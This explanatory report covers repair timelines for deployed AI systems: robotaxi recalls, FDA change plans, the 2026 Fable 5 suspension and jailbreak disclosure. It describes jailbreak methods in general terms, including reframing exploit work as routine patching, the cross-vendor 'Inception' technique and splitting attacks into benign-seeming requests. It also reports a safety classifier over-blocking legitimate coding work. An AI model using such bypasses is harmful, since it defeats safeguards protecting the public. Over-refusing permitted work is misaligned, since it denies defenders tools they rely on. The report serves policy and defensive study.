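| Waymo: hit a utility pole | 21 May 2024 | 29 May 2024 | 6 Jun 2024 | 10 Jun 2024 |
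| Cruise: braked unexpectedly | Before 12 Dec 2022 | In stages from 2023 | By 14 May 2024 | 19 Aug 2024 |
| Waymo: hit chains and gates | 4 Dec 2022 | 7 Nov 2024 | 26 Dec 2024 | 12 May 2025 |
| Waymo: passed school buses | 22 Sep 2025 | 5 Nov 2025 | 17 Nov 2025 | 10 Dec 2025 |
| Waymo: entered flooded roads | 20 Apr 2026 | Not ready at filing | Interim limits from 20 Apr | 1 May 2026 |
| Waymo: entered freeway construction zones | 11 Apr 2026 | 16 Jun 2026 | 29 Jun 2026 | 12 Jun 2026 |
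| Waymo: entered closed freeway lanes | Oct 2026 | Not ready in late November | Off freeways since mid-November | 19 Nov 2026 |
| Waymo: mishandled police directing traffic | Not given | By 6 Nov 2026 | 6 Nov 2026 | 19 Nov 2026 |

Six of these have the complete dates needed to separate engineering time from installation time. Engineering time here runs from the first known incident to the start of the rollout, so it includes the time taken to notice the problem.

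| Flaw | Engineering (days) | Installation (days) | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bending bus | 2 | Under 1 | 9 days after installation |
| Towed truck | 9 | 23 | 35 days after |
| Utility pole | 8 | 8 | 4 days after |
| School buses | 44 | 12 | 23 days after |
| Construction zones | 66 | 13 | 17 days before installation finished |
| Chains and gates | 704 | 49 | 137 days after |

Five of the six fleets had the update within 80 days of the first incident, faster than the four or five months typical of ordinary software. The comparison somewhat favours the robotaxis, because their owners control every car and each company judges for itself whether a flaw is "fixed" in these filings. The sample also includes only flaws serious enough for a recall, which presumably got priority.

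Waymo's fix for collisions with chains and gates took by far the longest. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions over two years, none with injuries. Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA began asking about it, and the final version of the fix only "significantly reduced" the likelihood of a collision. The last collision happened on 11 December 2024, during the seven-week rollout.

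At the other extreme, Cruise updated all its cars two days after one of them ran into the back of a San Francisco bus. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the rear section of the bus had hidden the front section from the car. The software kept predicting that the hidden front was moving forward and that the rear would follow, even as the bus slowed.

In the school bus case, most of the delay came before anyone decided to release a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first event to 22 September, but Waymo did not identify it as the first of a series until later. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. A safety committee approved an urgent release on 30 October, and the rollout began six days later. According to NHTSA, Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week at the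 time, so the fleet would have covered roughly 16 million miles between the first event and the last installation.

Operators can limit the harm much sooner by restricting where the cars drive. When a Waymo car drove into floodwater on 20 April 2026, the company restricted driving that same day in places and weather with a high flood risk, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It used map changes and weather controls, and didn't alter how the software responded to water. NHTSA's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dates the recall report to 1 May, eleven days after the interim limits took effect.

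Cruise was slower to restrict its fleet. It paused driverless service 24 days after one of its cars hit the pedestrian, and two days after California suspended its permits. NHTSA recorded that Cruise had sent the fix over the air to its supervised test cars and would repair the driverless ones before they returned to service. The driverless cars never returned to service, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

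Tesla's figures show what happens when a company doesn't own the cars. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives the number of Autopilot vehicles with the remedy, out of 2,031,220:

| Report filed | Vehicles with the remedy | Share | Still without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% | 209,254 |
| July 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% | 113,627 |
| October 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% | 48,789 |
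| January 2025 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% | 37,703 |
| January 2026 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% | 23,728 |

Most owners had the update within five months, but progress then slowed sharply, and fewer than 14,000 more cars were updated in all of 2025. The share is still high for two million privately owned cars. Waymo doesn't have this problem because, as InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* points out, it has no outside owners who could skip an update.

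### Which faults lay in learned components

The filings rarely make clear whether a trained model was at fault. In all nine Waymo and Cruise reports filed before November 2026, the field for the defect's cause is blank or marked as not reported, but the defect descriptions do name parts of the system. Modern driving software usually uses trained models to identify objects (perception) and estimate where they will go (prediction). Planning, which decides what the car should do, is more often a mixture of learned behaviour and written rules.

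The clearest candidates are failures of prediction. Besides the San Francisco bus case, they include one involving a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes how one Waymo car hit the pickup and a second hit it several minutes later. Both cars mispredicted the pickup's motion in the same way, whereas human drivers don't all make the same mistake at once.

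The collision with the utility pole was at least partly a failure of perception. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the software gave the pole a low "damage score", which apparently led the car to treat hitting it as harmless. The map also lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface. Waymo corrected both the score and the map. Like a safety classifier around a chatbot, the map change can prevent the collision even if the model still misjudges the pole.

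The school bus flaw came from an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. The fault was a regression, like the one behind the San Francisco bus collision, which came from a January release. Waymo's remedy gave waiting for the bus a higher priority than getting out of its way.

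NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes involving Autopilot in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were too weak for a system that needs constant human supervision. The recall therefore tried to make drivers pay attention, so it is not evidence about how quickly a company can repair a model.

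### Failures after the update

An update can reach every vehicle without solving the problem. NHTSA questioned the Autopilot remedy within five months. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and raises concerns based on crashes after the update and the agency's own tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. The 98.8% of cars that Tesla counted as remedied may therefore include some that did not have the whole remedy switched on.

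Waymo's fix for cars illegally passing school buses also fell short. When the company announced the recall in December 2025, it said it believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, and it declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished the update. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six.

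At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigation agency. No change to the prediction model would have prevented this, so Waymo also needed to fix the procedure for its human staff or stop the car from accepting that answer.

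Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. Better evidence would be the number of times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus and the share of those encounters in which they failed to wait.

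The construction-zone repair has the worst record so far. In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events, lifted the restrictions once it had put operational measures in place, and reimposed them after the later events. The June update, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), improved recognition of the zones, gave them priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also added information about planned closures and more help from remote staff.

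Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were involved in another 11 incidents in closed lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Soon afterwards, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing the traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, including those with the sixth-generation system, which the June recall didn't cover.

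The October failures may not have had the same cause as the earlier ones. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributed them to unusual circumstances and was still working on a remedy. There were no collisions or injuries. Whatever the cause, road workers faced the same flaw, and the June update had at best made it less common. Like retraining against known jailbreaks, the update seems to have dealt with the situations engineers had seen but not with all the others.

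Because of California's ban, Waymo will have to satisfy the state as well as finish the software before its cars can return to freeways there. This repair will therefore include approval time, which the earlier ones didn't.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

Approval time matters most for medical devices. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most devices that use AI before they go on sale, and a company that significantly changes a device may need a new review. In the most common kind of review, the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The FDA aims to decide these cases within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions.

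A company normally doesn't need a new submission for a security patch that only strengthens a device's cybersecurity and affects nothing else. A developer that retrains a model can't easily show that nothing else has changed, because retraining may alter the diagnosis for patients the flaw didn't affect.

In December 2022 Congress gave manufacturers a way around repeated reviews, the predetermined change control plan. The company describes future changes when it first applies, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes later without asking again. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

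- **Description of modifications:** exactly what the company intends to change, and whether the change will apply to every device or only to particular sites.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain and test the model, and deliver the update, with the results a new version must achieve.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, and of several changes together.

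Suppose a company sells a product that finds possible tumours in chest scans. The product's plan allows retraining on images from new scanners, provided the new version misses no more tumours than the old one and raises no more false alarms. If the company finds that the model performs badly on images from one manufacturer's scanner, it can retrain the model, run the agreed tests and release the update. If engineering takes 30 days and hospitals need another 45 to install the update, patients are protected after 75 days. A 90-day review before release would increase that to 165 days.

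The plan covers only changes the company foresaw. Suppose the same product misses tumours in patients with pacemakers, and the best repair is to add a second model that detects implants. The company would probably need a new review, because the plan doesn't include a second model. The plan also can't cover a change to the device's intended use, such as moving from chest scans to brain scans, and the company generally can't rewrite the plan without going back to the FDA. If a new version fails the agreed tests, the company can't release it under the plan, even if it fixes the flaw.

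This is a limitation for security because attackers look for weaknesses that the designers didn't anticipate. A company could write its plan broadly enough to allow retraining on any newly discovered error, but the FDA expects changes to be specific and testable. The most useful compromise is probably to specify the kind of repair, such as retraining the same model on additional images, without listing every flaw that might require it.

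Other duties still apply under the plan. A company that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health generally has to report the correction to the FDA within 10 working days. For serious cybersecurity vulnerabilities, FDA guidance from 2016 encourages manufacturers to inform customers within 30 days of learning of the problem and to distribute a fix within 60. A retrained model that needed a 90-day review would miss the 60-day target, so the manufacturer would have to reduce the risk in the meantime, for example by telling hospitals to disconnect the device from the network or to have a doctor read every scan.

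An update approved in advance still has to be installed. If the software runs on the manufacturer's servers, the update can reach every hospital at once. If it runs on a scanner in a hospital, technical staff may want to test the update with their other systems and find a time when no patient needs the machine.

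## The Claude Fable 5 suspension of June 2026, step by step

In June 2026, Anthropic needed a regulator's permission to release a repair after the US government restricted two of its models over a reported jailbreak. Chatbot developers don't normally need such permission.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June, but made only Fable 5 available to the general public. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the staff working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

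They did find narrower jailbreaks. In one case, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's documentation of the case.

### From release to shutdown

Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that someone could jailbreak the new models, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

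Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm. The software developer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute, and it logged the first error at 9:59 pm (Willison, 2026).

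The order was an export control, a legal restriction on giving foreigners access to goods or technology. It covered foreign nationals both abroad and inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. It also warns that companies might be using Fable 5 without realising it, for example through software that automatically adopts the latest model.

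### What the bypass did

Anthropic gave the report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who has helped write international standards for vulnerability disclosure. She described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the work as ordinary repair. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

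Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The two descriptions are compatible, because one way to test a patch is to run a script that tries the attack, and the same script can demonstrate the attack on an unpatched copy.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

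This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers hadn't obtained anything new from Fable 5, but weaker evidence about what their technique could obtain. They used known and planted vulnerabilities, so their experiment couldn't show whether the technique would work for difficult ones that only a model of this class can find. Testing that would require code in which weaker models find nothing. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe such a test.

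### The dispute

Officials complained mainly about how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Another account in Axios says Anthropic initially insisted that this was "not a real issue". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

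Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. A couple of weeks earlier, the administration had threatened export controls because Anthropic had given Mythos access to a foreign organisation that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had revoked that access without needing the threat, and denied that the company had refused to resolve the jailbreak. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. Most of these accounts are anonymous, and it is hard to tell from them who refused what on 12 June.

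In its statement that evening, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It complied with the order but argued that withdrawing models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It later called the behaviour a borderline case, a low-risk task that its classifiers block as a precaution.

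That description fits most of what the researchers did, but perhaps not the exploit. Under Anthropic's published rules for its cyber classifiers, finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find is low-risk, but developing exploits is high-risk and Fable 5 is supposed to block it. So the exploit looks like a real failure of the safeguards, though a minor one if Haiku 4.5 could write the same code.

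Moussouris objected to calling any of this a bypass. Defenders need a model to fix bugs, explain why the fixes matter and write tests for them, and she argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. On 15 June, dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they said other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the findings. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the letter carries less weight as a judgement of that report.

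An administration official told Axios that Fable 5 was treated differently because those other models do not reach the level of capability that Mythos set. If the model behind the safeguards is unusually dangerous, even a small hole in them is a reason to investigate quickly, before anyone knows how far it goes. But the public evidence favours Anthropic and the specialists on how serious this hole was.

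The complaint about slowness is harder to assess because neither Anthropic nor Axios gives the date Amazon first told Anthropic about the bypass. If Anthropic learned of it only that week, it had very little time to respond before the order.

### What the fix did

Anthropic trained an improved safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. In a very small fraction of cases, Fable 5 may still provide some information, but Anthropic says this isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

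Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made or how much they differed. The 99% is also a rate per attempt, so someone who keeps trying could well succeed eventually, although the answer may be of little use if it lacks detail.

The largest gap is the classifier's success rate against variants of an attack. In the Rapid Response experiment, variants got past the retrained classifier about sixteen times as often as the original attacks. At that ratio, a 1% failure rate on Amazon's technique would mean about 16% on reworded versions. Anthropic's classifier may do much better, but the published figure doesn't show whether it does.

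The company also acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. Moussouris had predicted this. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she pointed out that this work is what defenders do every day, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that within days of Fable 5's return, users complained that it had become more restrictive on coding tasks.

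### Engineering time and negotiation time

The incident went through all the usual stages of a repair, but only some of them have dates:

| Stage | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Amazon warned US officials | 11 June |
| Confirmation | Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and a report | By the evening of 12 June |
| Mitigation | Anthropic switched off both models | 12 June, about 10 pm |
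| Repair | Anthropic trained the new classifier | Not published |
| Validation | Government specialists tested it and asked for more changes | Not published |
| Release | The government lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day | 30 June and 1 July |
| Adoption | Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms regained access | Soon after 1 July |

Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. Anthropic hasn't said when it started training the classifier or when it had a working version, so the repair could have taken most of that time or very little of it. Other classifier updates have taken from 16 hours at Sangfor to several weeks for Anthropic's biology rules.

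The best account of how the time was spent comes from a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to try to prove that it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning further changes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency said the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more. The heads of various agencies then gradually gave their approval.

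If this is right, some version of the fix existed well before the controls ended, and the remaining time went to both engineering and persuasion. Anthropic doesn't mention the rejection. It says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since CAISI might have considered the safeguards strong in general but still wanted this vulnerability fixed.

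At least one step probably had little to do with the classifier. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks. Mythos 5 has fewer cyber safeguards than Fable 5, so this approval must have depended largely on who would use it. Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

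The response was very fast when measured by how long Fable 5 stayed exposed. Anthropic switched the model off about a day after Amazon's warning, so nobody could keep using the technique on it. Legitimate users had no access for the rest of the 19 days, while attackers could still use the other models that had reproduced the findings.

### CNAS's proposal for a standing process

CNAS published its analysis on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. CNAS considered the jailbreak's severity unresolved and blamed the crisis on the lack of an established procedure. It expects more such incidents, because any classifier learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples and will get some cases wrong.

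CNAS made four recommendations:

- CAISI and the National Security Agency should meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead.
- They should run a permanent process that takes in reports, reproduces each attack and its variants, and tries it on models across the industry.
- They should rate a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it survives long conversations and agentic tasks, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain it.
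- The government should match its response to that rating, with options ranging from a patch to identity checks or a full shutdown.

The second recommendation would have been the most useful in June. Trying the technique on rival models would have tested Anthropic's main defence within days, and trying variants would have supplied the number that is still missing. But CNAS sets no incident deadlines, so its process could also leave a model offline for weeks.

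Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to any new safeguards it builds after a significant jailbreak. For the most severe class of jailbreak, it says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. This partly answers the complaint that Anthropic was slow, though by the company's own assessment Amazon's finding would not have fallen into that class.

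### How the restrictions loosened

Anthropic reduced the false positives two months later with a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the new model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, before the June fix, but still trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's.

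Some of the 60% drop in interventions comes from a change in the rules rather than from the classifier making fewer mistakes. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source.

The looser rules don't seem to have made the model easier to break. In tests with an automated attacker that could send up to 400 messages per session, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. The security company Gray Swan got Fable 5.1 to identify known vulnerabilities and sometimes write inputs that demonstrated them, but got no working exploits. Anthropic notes that its policy now permits the help Gray Swan did get.

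This is close to what Amazon's researchers did in June. Within three months of the suspension, Anthropic openly allowed much of the behaviour that had led to it. That supports Moussouris's argument that defenders need this ability, although officials on 12 June didn't have the later test results.

The same tests provide some evidence about variants, though on the newer model. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1. In ten sessions, its testers split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and four of those sessions produced a working exploit. The testers always needed a second, weaker model to supply the critical steps, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results alone. This kind of attack would be hard to stop with a classifier, because defenders make the same individual requests, and blocking them would bring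 back the false positives that Anthropic had just removed.

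## Coordinated disclosure of model flaws

Amazon's chief executive could telephone the Treasury Secretary when the company's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, but most people who find a jailbreak can report it only through a web form or an email address. Several AI companies also exclude jailbreaks from their security reporting programmes. Software companies and security researchers argued over similar problems for years and mostly settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it only after the developer has had an agreed time to fix it.

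### The procedure for software

With a single vendor, the procedure has five steps:

1. **Private report.** The finder sends the vendor a description and a demonstration, usually to a published security address.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The vendor confirms that it has the report, then tries to reproduce the flaw.
3. **Embargo.** Both sides keep the details private for an agreed period, often 90 days.
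4. **Fix.** The vendor writes and tests a patch.
5. **Publication.** The vendor releases the patch with an advisory that credits the finder, who may then publish the technical details.

The deadline gives the vendor a reason to act, because the finder will eventually publish whether or not a patch is ready.

When products from several vendors share a flaw, a coordinator can handle disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center has done this since 1988, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). The center contacts the vendors, arranges a common embargo (45 days by default) and publishes a note when it ends, so no single company can suppress the finding. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the nonprofit MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, want AI companies to adopt this system.

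Coordinated disclosure depends on assumptions that usually hold for software: the finder can identify the vendor and the other products with the same flaw, and a patch that removes the flaw will be available by the end of the embargo. None of these is safe to assume for a trained model.

### Who the vendor is, and who else has the flaw

A customer who gets a bank's chatbot to misbehave can't easily tell whether to report the flaw to the bank, the model's developer or the cloud platform that runs the model. If the model is open-weight, whoever finds the flaw might also need to contact the companies that host it and the owners of models derived from it.

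Even when the developer is obvious, researchers may not know where to send a report. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that developers often maintain several inboxes for different kinds of report, and that experienced researchers don't always know which to use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have had to contact people they knew at the companies to get attention for their findings, but few researchers have such contacts.

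Finding the other affected models is harder still. Software products often share a vulnerability because they contain the same library, and engineers can look up which other products include it. The same jailbreak can work on rival chatbots that share no code an outsider could inspect, so the finder has to try the attack on each one. If an attack works 10% of the time, the finder needs 29 attempts per service, or 232 across eight services, and each attempt may break the company's usage policy.

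The person who finds a flaw has to report it to every organisation concerned. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a responsible researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations about one flaw, which could mean a day or more of filling in forms. Many people post jailbreaks on social media instead of reporting them.

### The CERT/CC note of April 2025

The best public test of software's coordinated disclosure procedure on jailbreaks is the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025). Dave Kuszmar reported the first jailbreak, which he called Inception, and Jacob Liddle reported the second. Both change the apparent context of a request. With almost identical wording, both worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot, and Inception also worked on Meta AI.

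The center contacted the vendors at different times and published the note on 25 April:

| Vendor | Notified | Days until publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Dated 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | Not listed | – | None |

The staggered dates suggest that even a professional coordinator needed time to work out whom to tell. The note lists X, the social network, as the vendor for Grok, although the AI company xAI developed the model. It also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but doesn't include Microsoft among the vendors contacted.

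DeepSeek's reply shows how awkwardly software vulnerability categories fit model flaws. The reports apparently included text that looked like the model's system prompt and internal parameters. DeepSeek said that the model had made these up and that no information had leaked, and it classed the finding as "a traditional jailbreak attack" instead of an architectural vulnerability. The center accordingly lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception. For software, that status normally means the product doesn't have the flaw, but DeepSeek had more or less agreed that people could get past its restrictions, and promised to keep improving them.

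The other six vendors have the status "Unknown". According to the note's section on solutions, various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but the note contains only DeepSeek's statement. An administrator can't learn from it which services changed, when they changed, or how often the attacks still worked afterwards. It also gives no version numbers for any of the models, although a software advisory would normally give the number of the first safe version.

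The center warned seven companies privately and published without including working prompts, which is more than most people who report jailbreaks do. It rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, so the vendors may have had more urgent work. But when the embargo ended, there was no documented fix from any of them.

### When a flaw counts as resolved

Kuszmar later disputed one company's claim to have dealt with his findings. In July 2026, he described seven ways to jailbreak language models in an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. According to AInauten News' summary of the article, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), the techniques worked on nearly all the major models, and Kuszmar wants companies to slow deployment until the models' safety has been researched on a large scale.

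Claude was vulnerable to two of the seven. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, Kuszmar told Anthropic about both, and the company marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market launch, he tried Inception again and found the same prompts still worked. He says even the most basic blocklist would have stopped them, and that Anthropic did not answer his emails. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives the launch date as 19 November, so the retest came almost nineteen months after CERT/CC published its note.

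This is one person's account of his own test. To judge it, one would need to know which Claude model he used, how many attempts he made, and whether the answers would have helped anyone do harm. The complaint is still serious because identical prompts are the easiest case. Repairs commonly fail on reworded attacks, but a developer that has the original prompts can run them against every new version with little effort.

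The same prompts could still work after Anthropic marked them resolved for at least two reasons. Anthropic may have closed the report without an effective fix. Or it may have fixed the model it had at the time and lost the fix in a later release, as it has replaced its models several times since April 2025. That would be a regression, which testing each release against a fixed set of old attacks should have caught. Users are unprotected either way, but the first problem calls for better handling of reports and the second for better release testing.

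Jailbreaks often keep working after they are discovered. Futurism describes a Ben-Gurion University study in which a technique found more than seven months earlier still worked on many leading models. The trend for Claude looks better. 0DIN found that 130 of the jailbreaks in its catalogue worked on one Claude model, 91 on its successor and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so the true number for that model was probably higher.

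Calling a model flaw "resolved" is too vague. A more informative notice would give the model version, the test date, the number of attempts, and the success rates for the reported prompts and for new variants. The company could repeat the test and update the notice at each release.

### Whether publication helps attackers

Publishing a software vulnerability informs attackers as well as defenders, but the attack no longer works on a machine with a complete patch, however many people know about it. If a mitigation only reduces the attack's success rate, people who learn of the attack can still sometimes make it work.

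Suppose ten people a day use a secret jailbreak that always works, giving ten successes a day. The developer then installs a filter that stops 95% of attempts, leaving one success every two days. If the finder now publishes the prompts and 1,000 people a day try them, there will be 50 successes a day, five times as many as before the filter. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why waiting for a fix before publishing is a weaker safeguard for models than for software.

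Keeping a jailbreak secret offers less protection if attackers could easily find it themselves. By FAR.AI's estimates, jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 are so cheap to develop that keeping one secret would hardly inconvenience a determined attacker. Fable 5 is much harder to break, so publishing a jailbreak for it would greatly reduce the money and skill attackers need. Experts can be much quicker than such estimates suggest. CNAS notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to test it.

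Less skilled attackers would gain most from a published jailbreak prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training members to jailbreak models so they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks.

It also matters who can act on the warning. Users who learn that an assistant obeys hidden text in emails can disconnect it from their inbox, but few can do anything about a chatbot that will explain how to make nerve agents. The people who need to know about the second flaw are governments and other developers, whose models may share it.

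For the most dangerous jailbreaks, a sensible compromise is to publish the type of technique, the models affected and the developer's response, but withhold the prompts and the models' answers. CERT/CC's note did roughly this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make a similar proposal, in which confidentiality agreements could cover full prompts and harmful outputs but would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed.

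### What the companies accept

AI companies' rules for reporting jailbreaks differ a lot. The table shows the rules in August 2026, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI.

| Company | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Who can use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for CBRN jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | A non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages |
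| Anthropic | Bounty for CBRN jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even of resolved flaws |
| Anthropic | Programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No non-disclosure agreement and no payment; the finder may publish after agreeing the timing |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in the product | Any user | No guarantee of action |
| Meta | Excluded from its disclosure programme | – | – |
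| SpaceXAI | A safety email address, outside its bounty programme | Anyone | No known commitment to respond |

The programmes at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI cover conventional security problems, such as getting into another user's account, so a researcher with a working biological jailbreak for one of their models has no suitable place to send it.

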